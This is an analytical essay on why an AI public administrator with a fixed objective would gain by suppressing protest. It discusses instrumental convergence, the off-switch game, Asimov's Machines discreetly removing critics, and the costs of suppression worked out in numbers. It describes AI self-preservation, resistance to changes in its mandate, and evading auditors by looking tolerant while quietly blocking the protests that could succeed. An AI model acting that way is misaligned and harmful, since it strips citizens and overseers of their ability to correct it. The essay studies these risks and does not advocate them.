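# Why an AI administrator with a fixed, mandated objective would suppress protest

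## What does it mean to give an AI administrator a fixed objective?

An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or carries out public decisions, such as allocating services, granting permits or directing police. Its mandate is the statute or design document that sets its goal. The goal is a fixed objective if the mandate leaves no room for doubt about whether it is right. The administrator then treats the goal as certainly right and will not revise it, whatever people say or do.

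The worry is that such an administrator would suppress protest, meaning public, collective objection to a decision or a mandate, from petitions and marches to civil disobedience. Protesters often hope to change what the administrator aims for. An administrator with a fixed objective will not change its aim in response, but protest can still delay its work or lead a legislature to rewrite the mandate. Both are losses by the administrator's own measure, so it has a reason to suppress the protest, but only in the sense that doing so would raise its expected score. The argument does not require the system to be hostile or to feel anything.

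### From statute to objective function

An objective function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists call this a utility function, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines as a weighting that describes "the desirability of different outcomes". An administrator with such a function calculates each action's expected score by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability given the action, then adding up the products. It takes the action with the highest expected score. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where U is the objective function.

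Few statutes set a fixed objective of this kind, but a drafter can write one in several ways. The law may name a quantity to minimize, such as average ambulance response time. It may set a target, such as answering 95 per cent of housing applicants within 60 days, so that an answer on day 61 counts no more than no answer. Or it may list several goods and give each a weight. The weights work as exchange rates. If a minute of delay subtracts 2 points and a ton of carbon subtracts 1, the administrator will accept a minute's delay to save more than two tons of carbon. Human officials can leave such rates vague and settle them case by case, but a programmer has less freedom, because leaving a good off the list gives it a weight of zero.

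Boston's public schools tried something close to a weighted list in 2017, when a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won a competition to redesign the city's school buses and then redesigned its school start times. Ellen P. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, describes the episode in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). The team's program looked for a timetable that would start high schools later, get younger children home before dark, support pupils with special needs, cut costs and distribute the good start times more evenly among racial groups. *From School Buses to Start Times*, a paper on the model, describes a formulation that can include any number of community objectives alongside transport costs. The people who commissioned the timetable could therefore add a goal or change a weight, while the program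 could only search for the best timetable under the goals it had.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about the goal

Suppose a city gives an AI administrator a mandate that assigns 100 points to a finished flood barrier, and residents along the river protest against the barrier. The administrator can be as unsure as anyone about whether the ground will bear the weight, what the steel will cost or how high the river will rise. It can assign probabilities to these facts and revise them as evidence comes in, but it has no such probability for the claim that the barrier is worth building.

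The alternative is objective uncertainty, in which the administrator assigns probabilities to several candidate objectives and can learn more about which of them it ought to pursue. It scores an action by averaging the action's scores under each candidate, weighted by that candidate's probability. With a fixed objective, one candidate has probability 1 and every rival has probability 0. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the old probability by a measure of how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. A rival objective that starts at probability 0 therefore stays there, however many people protest.

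*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models whether a machine would let a person switch it off, says that such an agent "takes its reward function for granted". The paper adds that doubt about the goal makes no difference if the agent has no way to learn more. Suppose the administrator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the barrier is worth 100 points and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth minus 50. If no evidence could shift those odds, it would behave as if the barrier were certain to be worth 85 points. A legislature therefore would not make the objective less fixed merely by admitting in a preamble that it might be wrong.

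### Information about means and information about ends

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the value of information in the usual formal way, as the difference between what an agent can expect to achieve by deciding with the information and by deciding without it. In this idealised model, a protester's knowledge never has negative value to an administrator, and it has zero value when it would not affect any of the administrator's decisions.

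Suppose the administrator can build the barrier along a short route or a long one. The short route earns the full 100 points if the ground is firm and nothing if it is soft, and the administrator puts the chance of soft ground at 20 per cent. The long route is sure to work but earns only 90 points because it takes more time. The short route has an expected score of 80, so the administrator builds the long one. Now suppose the residents, who have dug cellars along the short route, know whether the ground is firm and will tell the administrator. There is an 80 per cent chance that it will learn the ground is firm and build the short route for 100 points. Otherwise it will build the long one for 90. Its expected score is now 98, so the residents' knowledge raises the expected score by 8 points. Facts like these, which help to reach a given goal, are information about means.

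The same residents may also object that the barrier will cut the neighbourhood off from the river. If the mandate does not include access to the river, their objection is information about ends: evidence that the goal itself is wrong or incomplete. This information has no value to an administrator with a fixed objective, because it cannot change any decision made under the mandate.

Real protests mix the two. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas et al., 2019) records that Boston's school committee unanimously approved the start-time reform in December 2017. Families then saw the timetable, which changed 84 per cent of start times and would move some children from a 9:30 start to 7:15 in the morning. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 testified against the plan. Many of them brought facts. Parents with several children would have to manage as many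 as three bus schedules and pay for more after-school care, and teenagers would finish too late for their jobs. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil-rights lawyers' group objected that poorer households, which have less flexibility, would find it hard to adjust. Their objection concerned equity, a goal already included in the model.

Other objections were to the goals themselves. Protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms", and the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* reports a request that the district start from "a different value", respect for students and families. One parent, quoted in a press report on the website of the parents' group QUEST, made both kinds of complaint: "Your algorithm does not value our kids. Your algorithm doesn't work."

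Whether a protest gives information about means or shows that the objective is incomplete depends on the mandate. The extra childcare bills are information about means if the objective counts household costs, and evidence that the objective is incomplete if it doesn't. So the narrower the mandate, the larger the share of any protest that a fixed-objective administrator has no use for.

Boston kept the new bus routes but dropped the new start times, which it could do because the goals belonged to people who were free to change their minds. It is less clear whether they were right to do so. Under the plan, about 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 o'clock. Under the old timetable, that slot was the most common one only for white students, and only 39 per cent of them had it. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the decisive meeting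 came from wealthier parts of the city, and The Regulatory Review points out that a more stable timetable would have been less equitable. Protest is therefore evidence of very uneven quality about what the goals should be. A sensible administrator might weigh it and still refuse, but an administrator with a fixed objective would have no reason to weigh it at all.

### Suppression and ordinary enforcement

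Suppression is any act, forceful or not, that makes protest less likely, smaller or less effective without answering the protesters' complaint. Moving the barrier to keep the neighbourhood's access to the river would also shrink the protest, but it would not be suppression, because it answers the complaint. A reply that deals honestly with the objection also counts as an answer, even if it ends in a refusal.

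Ordinary enforcement against violence differs from suppression, though it can also shrink a crowd. If a protester throws a petrol bomb at the builders' depot, police who arrest the thrower are responding to the bomb. One test is whether the administrator would do the same to a supporter of the barrier who had thrown it. The scope of the response also matters. An administrator that arrests the bomber and then bans every march for a month has moved from enforcement to suppression, because the other marchers were not violent.

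Civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to make their point, is harder to classify as either enforcement or repression. Residents who chain themselves to an excavator hurt nobody, and removing them is lawful but also weakens the protest. It is probably fairest to compare their treatment with how the administrator treats anyone else who blocks a building site. Preventive repression acts before a protest happens, for example by refusing a permit or obstructing organisers. It is the hardest to justify as enforcement, because no violence has yet taken place and the administrator is acting on its own forecast.

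### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources, survival and an unchanged goal. On this view, an administrator mandated to build flood barriers would tend to protect its own survival even if the mandate didn't mention it. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

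Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, because both would improve its play. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds an attempt to make the robot play checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would then play less chess, and it judges the proposal by its current goal.

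Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental values, because these raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes self-preservation, acquiring resources and what he calls goal-content integrity, which means preventing changes to one's final goals. The argument for integrity does not extend to subgoals, which an agent will readily revise when it learns something new. He considers goal-content integrity in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software can copy itself and it need not matter which copy carries on. A protest that demands newer software under the same mandate therefore threatens an AI administrator very little compared with one that demands an amended mandate.

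The thesis is weaker than it may sound. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading, since most people have good reason to file a tax return but no drive to do so. He also holds that we can use the thesis to predict an agent's aims but not how the agent will pursue them, so we cannot use it to predict whether an administrator would stall, lobby or send the police. As an exception, Omohundro allows that a system facing destruction may accept a partial change to its goals as the lesser loss. An administrator threatened with abolition might accept an amendment to its objective for the same reason, without having learned anything about what people need. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a means can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it.

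### From Dubarle to Asimov

Worries about governing machines are nearly as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. In *La machine à gouverner* (2010), Triclot counts the review among the first articles on the new calculating machines in the general press and reads it as a dystopia. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, that would collect data on markets and opinion, predict how people would react and work out the state's best move. The state would become the shrewdest player in every game and could, without outside violence, offer everyone else a choice between swift ruin and cooperation with the plan (French text reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre, *Règne machinal*, 2021).

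Dubarle doubted that the machine could work soon, because people change the rules as they play. Pollsters had just miscalled the American presidential election. He saw only two ways to make the public predictable enough. Either the masses would be so unaware that informed players could exploit them, perhaps by organising a paralysis of mass consciousness, or people would leave the game to a privileged few out of goodwill. This too is a reason to keep the public quiet, since protest would upset the machine's forecasts. An administrator with a fixed objective would have a reason even if its forecasts were perfect, because protest lowers its score.

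Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) and replied that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The danger he saw was that some people might use such machines to tighten their control over the rest. He contrasted "know-how", the skill of accomplishing our purposes, with "know-what", by which we determine what those purposes are to be, and he extended the warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines "of flesh and blood". His remark about crudeness described the computers of his day and is now out of date, but his warning about people still applies, because people draft every mandate and some of them may be content to see a protest fail.

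"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), imagines such suppression. Machines run the world economy under a law that forbids them to harm humanity or, through inaction, allow it to come to harm. When small errors begin to appear, Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, blames the Society for Humanity, a movement whose members he suspects of disobeying the Machines' instructions. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make applicants for those posts swear that they do not belong to it.

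The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are already dealing with the Society. Because losing the Machines would wreck the economy and so harm humanity, their first priority is to preserve themselves. She infers that they have been making the errors on purpose, each just large enough to dislodge an opponent. One man loses a factory and finds other work, and an engineer loses charge of a canal. The Machines do only minimal harm to anyone and never explain their actions to the people affected.

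The story shows that the argument requires neither a cruel goal nor a violent method, though it isn't evidence about real systems. Byerley objects that the Society must then be right, and that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that mankind never had a say. In her account, the Machines treat the members' disobedience as a bias to measure and correct for, and she never suggests that they treated the members' complaint as evidence about what is good for humanity.

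## Why would a fixed objective make protest an obstacle?

The argument has four premises:

1. The administrator takes the action with the highest expected score under its mandate.
2. Protest lowers that expected score, because it can delay the work, lead to a change in the mandate or show other people that resistance is possible.
3. Nothing that protesters say about the goal can raise the score, because the objective is fixed.
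4. The administrator has some means of suppression that costs fewer points than it saves.

If all of this is true, the administrator scores higher by suppressing the protest than by leaving it alone. By definition, an administrator with a fixed objective maximises its score and learns nothing from complaints about the goal. Whether a protest threatens the score and whether the administrator can easily suppress it are questions of fact, with answers that will differ from one protest to another.

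Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, derives a more general result about any agent whose goal people have the power to override. An agent that would expect to score X if nobody ever intervened, and to lose L if somebody did, has an expected score of X − vL, where v is the probability of intervention. This score falls as v rises, so the agent does better, other things being equal, where people are less inclined to intervene. Clark concedes that the result is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met. The main condition is that the goal is "settled", meaning that the agent assigns no value to intervention as a way of correcting either its goal or its own mistakes in pursuing it. This is stricter than having a fixed objective, because an administrator that is certain the flood barrier is worth building may still expect the residents to catch errors in the drawings, and would then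 lose something by silencing them.

### How protest costs points

The simplest way for protest to lower the administrator's score is to delay the barrier. Residents can do this without persuading anyone, by lodging objections, refusing to let surveyors in or sitting down in front of the excavators. The number of points lost depends on how the drafter wrote the mandate. If the mandate deducts 1 point for each month the barrier is late, a six-month blockade loses the administrator 6 points. If it sets a deadline and awards nothing for a late barrier, a one-day blockade at the wrong moment can lose the administrator all 100.

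A change to the mandate can also count as a loss for the administrator. Suppose the residents persuade the council to add river access to the list of goals, and the amended mandate would lead to a lower barrier with gates. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the administrator judges this prospect by its current goal. If the gated barrier earns 40 points on the old scale, the amendment loses it 60 points, even if everybody in the city would be better off. This assumes that the objective is tied to the mandate's current wording. An administrator whose goal was to follow whatever statute was in force would lose nothing merely because the statute changed.

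Dutch engineers suffered both kinds of loss when they tried to close the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal inlet in the south-west of the Netherlands. The Delta Act of 1958 called for closing it completely, according to *Oosterscheldekering*, a short history by the Watersnoodmuseum, the Dutch flood museum. Protest was growing by 1968. Fishermen, oyster farmers, environmental activists and lawyers formed a study group, and Zeeuwse Ankers' *Oosterschelde barrier* describes their technical arguments as sound. Construction began anyway. The builders had made three islands, closing 5 of the inlet's 9 kilometres, when the unrest halted the work. The government appointed a commission and in 1976 settled on a barrier that lets the tide through. According to Steenepoorte's *The storm surge barrier in the Eastern Scheldt*, the change of plan also meant ending the existing contracts. An administrator whose objective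 was to close the inlet would have lost years to the protest and then failed to meet the objective at all.

Protest can also lower the administrator's score on other projects. When residents stop one barrier, people elsewhere learn that they might stop theirs. Suppose the administrator has nine more barriers to build, each worth 100 points, in towns where nobody has complained yet. If a defeat at the first barrier raises the chance of losing each of the others by 3 percentage points, it lowers the administrator's expected score by a further 27 points. The administrator therefore has a reason to act against even a small protest over a trivial decision, and to make any concession quietly.

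### Mandates that penalise unrest and mandates that never mention it

A drafter can write a penalty for protest into the mandate. A city might tell the administrator to keep public order and subtract a point for every thousand people who march. Marches then lower its score even if they delay nothing and no legislator hears of them. This clause gives the administrator as much reason to concede as to suppress. It regains the same points whether people stay home because the city has moved the barrier or because the police have closed the square, so it will choose whichever takes fewer resources. A legislature that dislikes the result can delete the clause or rewrite it so that only violence counts.

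A mandate that never mentions protest is harder to repair. Under the flood-barrier mandate, the administrator earns points for a barrier, and the drafters may never have thought about crowds at all. Protest matters to the administrator only through its effect on the barrier, so it has reason to suppress only the protests that threaten the barrier. It can allow a noisy march that has no prospect of changing anything, because the march loses it no points, but a polite petition from a dozen hydrologists is a serious threat if it is likely to sway the council. The administrator could therefore look tolerant most of the time, and an auditor who counted the marches it had allowed would learn little about how it treats the few protests that could succeed.

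The administrator's incentive to suppress protest comes from the goal itself, just as the chess robot's resistance to being switched off does, so no clause can be deleted to remove it.

### The flood barrier in numbers

The mandate gives 100 points for a finished barrier and nothing otherwise. If the administrator leaves the protest alone, there is a 0.30 probability that the residents will stop the barrier. The administrator could instead refuse them permits and obstruct their organisers, which would cost 5 points and cut the probability to 0.02. The expected scores are:

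- leave the protest alone: 0.70 × 100 = 70
- suppress it: 0.98 × 100 − 5 = 93

The administrator therefore suppresses the protest. For the general rule, let V be the value of the project, p0 the probability that protest stops it if the administrator does nothing, p1 the probability after suppression, and c the cost of suppression. Suppression has the higher expected score when

(1 − p1)V − c > (1 − p0)V,

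which simplifies to

(p0 − p1)V > c.

In the example, suppression saves 28 points and costs 5.

With the other numbers unchanged, the administrator would give up as many as 28 points to suppress this protest. It would also give up the 5 points to suppress a much weaker one, as long as the chance of success was above 7 per cent. It would leave the residents alone only if the barrier were worth less than about 18 points. Suppression protects more points as V rises, so the incentive is strongest for the projects worth the most under the mandate.

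Suppression loses the administrator few points here, partly because of what the mandate counts. Using officials' time lowers the score if the objective includes the budget. The residents' fear of arrest doesn't lower it unless a drafter included that fear in the objective, and the same is true of the loss to neighbours who would have liked to hear the residents. What the residents know about the ground has value, but that may not be enough to prevent suppression. In the earlier example, this knowledge was worth 8 points. If suppression also meant losing it, the total loss would rise to 13 points, still well below 28.

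Giving way is a third possibility. Suppose another route would keep the neighbourhood's access to the river and end the protest. If it earned 88 points, suppression would still be the better choice at 93. If it earned 95, the administrator would build it, even though it still assigned no value to the residents' river access. Clark lists four responses to a possible override: accepting it, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the power, and removing the power. On Clark's account, the argument establishes that the incentive exists, but which response is best depends on how much each would set back the objective. Clark's formula also subtracts a term for attempts that provoke the intervention they aim to avoid. The barrier example leaves out this backlash, so it may make suppression look better than it is.

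### The off-switch game

The barrier example assumes that the administrator gains nothing by letting the residents have their say. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows when that assumption holds. In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over the possible values of U. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, so both receive the same payoff.

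The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, an outcome worth 0.

| Robot's move | If the human would press the switch | If the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
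| Announce and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of worth U proceed. The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the expected payoff from waiting minus the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who lets the action proceed if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. Δ is then never below zero, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Suppose the robot gives a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 2, and switching off has a payoff of 0. Waiting has an expected payoff of 6, because the human will stop the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Even if the robot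 is 99 per cent confident that the action is good, waiting is slightly better, at 9.9 against 9.8 for acting at once. The robot loses nothing by letting the human decide, and the decision depends on whether U is negative, so waiting can't lower the expected payoff.

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U, the value of its action. If U is positive, acting at once is worth U and waiting is worth π(U) × U, where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed. The robot therefore loses (1 − π(U)) × U by waiting, which is zero only if the human is certain to let the action proceed. So waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then it is no better than acting at once.

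If U is 100 for the barrier and there is a 0.70 probability that the residents let the work proceed, the formula gives waiting an expected value of 70, which is 30 points less than a barrier that is certain to be built. The rule for suppression uses the same calculation but also accounts for the value lost by suppressing protest and the chance that suppression fails. The corollary also implies that an administrator with a fixed objective would see residents who object as mistaken. Under that objective the barrier is certainly worth building, so the administrator would treat the protest itself as evidence that people are poor judges.

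### People who make mistakes

Nobody is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a noisy human, who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is near zero, the person almost always chooses correctly, and as it becomes very large, the choice approaches a coin toss. A person with a β of about 118 would let a 100-point barrier proceed 70 per cent of the time and a 1,000-point barrier more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This pattern fits protest badly, though it is reasonable for a choice between two products. Large projects disturb more people than small ones, so a barrier ten times as valuable might well draw a bigger crowd.

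Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's worth, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The term with Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. The benefit of the human's judgement offsets this loss, and that benefit grows with the robot's doubt and with how closely the human's decisions track U. As the robot approaches certainty, σ² goes to zero, and so does the benefit. For the barrier, that leaves a loss of 100 × 0.30, or 30 points again.

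Waiting also has no benefit, however uncertain the robot is, if the robot models the human as allowing the action with a fixed probability p, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth p times the action's expected value, which lies between that value and zero. The robot can get the full expected value by acting at once, or zero by switching itself off, so waiting is never better than the better of these two options and equals it only in special cases.

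An administrator may predict demonstrations very accurately from past turnout, the weather and the day of the week. But if these forecasts are all it knows about protest, it will treat protest as an interruption unrelated to whether its decision is good. It then has no reason to wait for people's response, even if its designers made it uncertain about its goal.

Later papers relax the assumptions about error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of human mistakes. Whether the robot should defer then depends on how confident it is in its own choice compared with the human's. The paper models a person who errs as a rational person with the opposite preferences, so the robot faces a partner with some probability and an opponent otherwise. This is a mathematical convenience, but it means that a protester's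 honest mistake counts the same as hostility in the calculation. The paper adds that a robot will not let a person decide if it rates that person as too irrational, even when its whole purpose is the person's good.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends a message about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate the human's utility, U. Again, the robot does not disable its off-switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about U.

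Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, however, that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty about what its user wants matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Designers of a public system would face this trade-off in thousands of decisions a day.

### From one person with a switch to a crowd with placards

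Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend their game to represent messier situations, including those with many humans, deception and physical coercion. Its central comparison applies to a protest, though several of its other features do not. If protesters might stop the administrator, and it is certain that stopping would be wrong, it can only lose by waiting for their decision.

Protesters cannot override the administrator themselves, so they try to move a council, court or regulator that can. Clark separates the capacity to override an agent from the propensity to use that capacity. The people who hold the override are few compared with the people the agent governs, and political pressure is one of the things that move them. A march therefore raises the council's propensity to amend the mandate without changing its capacity to do so. Unlike the robot in the game, the administrator can make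 an override less likely without disabling the switch, by keeping the crowd small or keeping the council from hearing about it. An inspector who checked only whether the council could still stop the barrier would not detect this.

A crowd also has no single utility function. In the game, U is the human's own utility, so the human is by definition the authority on it. But the administrator serves both residents beside the river, who may want access to the water, and people further inland, who may want to stay dry. A march gives good evidence of what the marchers want and weaker evidence of what everyone else wants, as the Boston timetable showed. Theorem 1 supports deferring to a person whose decisions are reliably right. How far a given crowd meets that condition is an open question each time, so the theorem doesn't imply that an uncertain administrator should obey whoever turns out.

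*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that its main results depend on the human being able to press the switch without losing anything, and that the game also assumes shared payoffs and a single round. Protesters, however, can lose a day's pay and perhaps spend a night in a cell. People with mild objections therefore stay at home, so an empty street is poor evidence of consent, and the administrator can empty it further by increasing what protesters stand to lose. The single-round assumption matters too, because a protest that succeeds this year makes the next one more likely.

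The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code on the old system scores 3 points, and running new code on the new system scores 5. New code crashes the old system, which scores −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, which scores −1.

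If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, and the pair average 1 point. They average 1.75 points if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational person's aims can do better by sometimes acting without asking.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that observes everything the person observes never needs to ask. An administrator with a fixed objective assumes that residents can't tell it anything new about which goals to pursue, so asking them could be worthwhile only for what they know about how to achieve those goals.

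### If the mandate is right

The off-switch paper itself contains a good case for not deferring. A driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. What the car should do is clear, and the child cannot judge its driving, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. (The point is about the child's limited reasoning, and they add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.)

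A defender of the AI administrator can make a similar argument for the barrier. If it really is worth 100 points and the residents are wrong, a 30 per cent chance of losing it is bad for everyone, including the residents. According to Steenepoorte, the 1953 flood that led to the Delta Act drowned 1,835 people. Elected governments regularly build things despite objections, and an official who gave up at the first protest would build very little. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues similarly that persistence through setbacks makes an AI agent useful for long projects, so designers cannot simply remove it. Clark also cites formal work by Milli and colleagues in which an agent that acts on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows instructions to the letter.

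This reply is correct that if an objective captures everything that matters, a good agent maximises it and people who object to the result are mistaken. But that requires a mandate that values the barrier, the river and protest itself correctly. A council that hears the residents out and then builds the barrier overrides the protest without suppressing it. An administrator that bans the march also takes away the residents' chance to make their case, and 5 points is fair for that loss only if the mandate has valued it correctly.

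Let W be the barrier's true value to the city, including everything the mandate omits, and suppose that suppressing the protest actually does 5 points of harm. Suppression then changes the city's expected welfare by 0.28W − 5, which is a gain if W is above about 18 and a loss if it is below. The administrator uses 100 in its calculation whatever W is. It would therefore suppress the protest even if W were 10 or −50, and the city would lose one of its ways of finding out what the barrier is worth.

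The worry about fixed objectives therefore depends on mandates being incomplete or mistaken enough to matter. The toddler's car is reassuring because its goal is simple and the adults who set that goal can change it. A mandate for a city is much harder to write, and the protesters may be among the people who are supposed to be able to change it.

In the Eastern Scheldt, the mandate did leave something out. A closed dam would have destroyed the inlet's saltwater plants and animals and ended its mussel and oyster farming. After the protests, the government asked for studies of a design that would guarantee the safety of the people of Zeeland and keep the original environment. Steenepoorte reports that the resulting barrier has 62 steel gates, which normally stand open, preserving about three-quarters of the natural tidal range, and close when a storm surge is coming. The fishermen were right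 that the plan was incomplete, and the government acted on their objection without giving up flood protection. Still, the region had to wait until 1986 for its barrier, and we would judge the protest very differently today if another storm like that of 1953 had come first.

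## How would the incentive shape policing and protest permits?

Under the rule (p0 − p1)V > c, an administrator suppresses a protest when doing so saves more points than it loses. If several methods pass that test, it chooses the one with the largest net gain. If police broke up the residents' march by force, the chance of losing the barrier would fall from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, but the administrator would lose 20 points to overtime, injuries and lawsuits, leaving a net gain of 9. Refusing permits and obstructing organisers would be slightly less effective but would lose only 5 points, leaving a net gain of 23. The administrator would therefore choose permit refusals and obstruction over force, even though it has no preference for gentler methods.

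### Tolerance, surveillance and severity

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models an authority that controls a population through three settings. Tolerance is the highest level of dissent it lets pass. Surveillance is the chance that it notices the mildest act of dissent, and it is more likely to notice stronger acts. Severity is the size of the punishment. Each person has a desired level of dissent between 0 and 1, and a boldness, which measures how much they care about acting on that desire compared with avoiding punishment.

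The authority's utility in each round is

U = −α × (total dissent expressed) − (total punishment imposed),

where α is the weight it puts on dissent relative to the cost of punishing people. Both terms are losses, so the best possible score is zero, which it gets when everyone is silent and it punishes nobody. The formula has no term for learning from dissent. A contented population and a frightened one earn the authority the same score if both keep quiet.

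This authority resembles an AI administrator whose mandate penalises unrest, except that it cannot reduce people's desire to dissent by addressing their complaints, as Boston did when it dropped the new start times. The assumption that surveillance costs the authority nothing is also unrealistic, though less so as software takes over the watching.

People whose desired dissent lies within the authority's tolerance comply, which for them means saying everything they want to say. The rest either self-censor, cutting their dissent back to the tolerated level, or defy the authority and risk punishment. If every offence carries the same punishment, a person of boldness β defies when their desired dissent is above

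(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ),

where τ is tolerance, ν is surveillance and ψ is severity. (If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, nobody of that boldness defies.) Take a boldness of 2, a tolerance of 0.2, a surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 1. The threshold is then 0.6. Someone with a desired dissent of 0.5 cuts back to 0.2, while someone at 0.7 expresses all of it. If the authority doubles the severity, the threshold rises to 1.4. Desired dissent cannot exceed 1, so everyone of that boldness now stays within the limit, although nobody has become less angry.

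The pattern reverses if the punishment grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect. People with moderate grievances then defy the authority, because it often misses small offences and punishes them lightly. The angriest people express only part of what they would like to.

More surveillance can silence people even if the rules stay the same. Daymude and colleagues give an example from June 2013, when the press revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately, though reading them was still legal.

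### Silence without punishment

Daymude and colleagues prove that, for any population, the authority has a policy that ends all dissent without punishing anyone. The authority tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and threatens a punishment severe enough to deter the most determined person. If the punishment is the same for everyone, the authority can find the necessary severity by multiplying each person's desired dissent by their boldness and taking the highest result. For example, if the most determined resident has a desired dissent of 0.9 and a boldness of 5, any severity above 4.5 is enough. Everyone keeps quiet, so the authority makes no arrests and its score is zero.

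The proof assumes that people believe the threat and that each of them decides alone. The second assumption is a large one, since protest is a way of deciding together. Daymude and colleagues also concede that a real authority is unlikely to know everyone's desires or to be free to impose such a policy at once. They therefore simulate an authority that adjusts its policy by trial and error, starting from a random, moderate one. In each round, which represents days to weeks, it makes a small random change to one setting and keeps the change unless its total costs rise.

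In one run, the authority governed 100,000 people with an average desired dissent of about 0.25 and an average boldness of about 2. It began by tolerating little dissent, but its surveillance and punishments were too weak to enforce the limit, and people ignored it. Punishing most of the population would have taken a lot of resources, so the authority relaxed the limit. By about round 250, it allowed all dissent.

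Then the authority reversed course, and over the next 500 rounds it lowered its tolerance while raising surveillance and severity. People with strong views gave up a little dissent to stay within the limit, and gave up more each time the limit fell. Punishment peaked around round 750, when the boldest people were still defying the authority. As severity kept rising, most of them gave in too, and by round 5,000 there was almost no dissent left to punish.

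The authority's utility function was the same when it allowed everything as when it allowed almost nothing. A city that judged its AI administrator by the first 250 rounds would see no reason to worry. Daymude and colleagues compare the run to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, which invited criticism of the government before a crackdown sent thousands of critics to camps and exile. Only the sequence of events is similar, because the simulated authority doesn't plan ahead and arrives at its crackdown by trial and error.

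The outcome was different in bolder populations. Daymude and colleagues varied the averages for desired dissent and boldness, running each combination 50 times for 10,000 rounds. When desired dissent was moderate and boldness high enough, the authority almost never found a policy that silenced people, and it came to tolerate essentially all dissent. Each small step towards repression meant punishing many people who would not back down, so the authority undid it. Even in populations that eventually fell silent, greater boldness delayed the silence disproportionately. When people censor themselves before the authority has punished anyone, its later steps towards repression require less punishment.

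Relying on this result against a capable AI administrator would be unwise. A more severe policy would silence bold populations too, but the simulated authority doesn't find it because it tries only small changes. An administrator that could test policies on a model of the city before applying them might adopt the severe policy without any intermediate steps.

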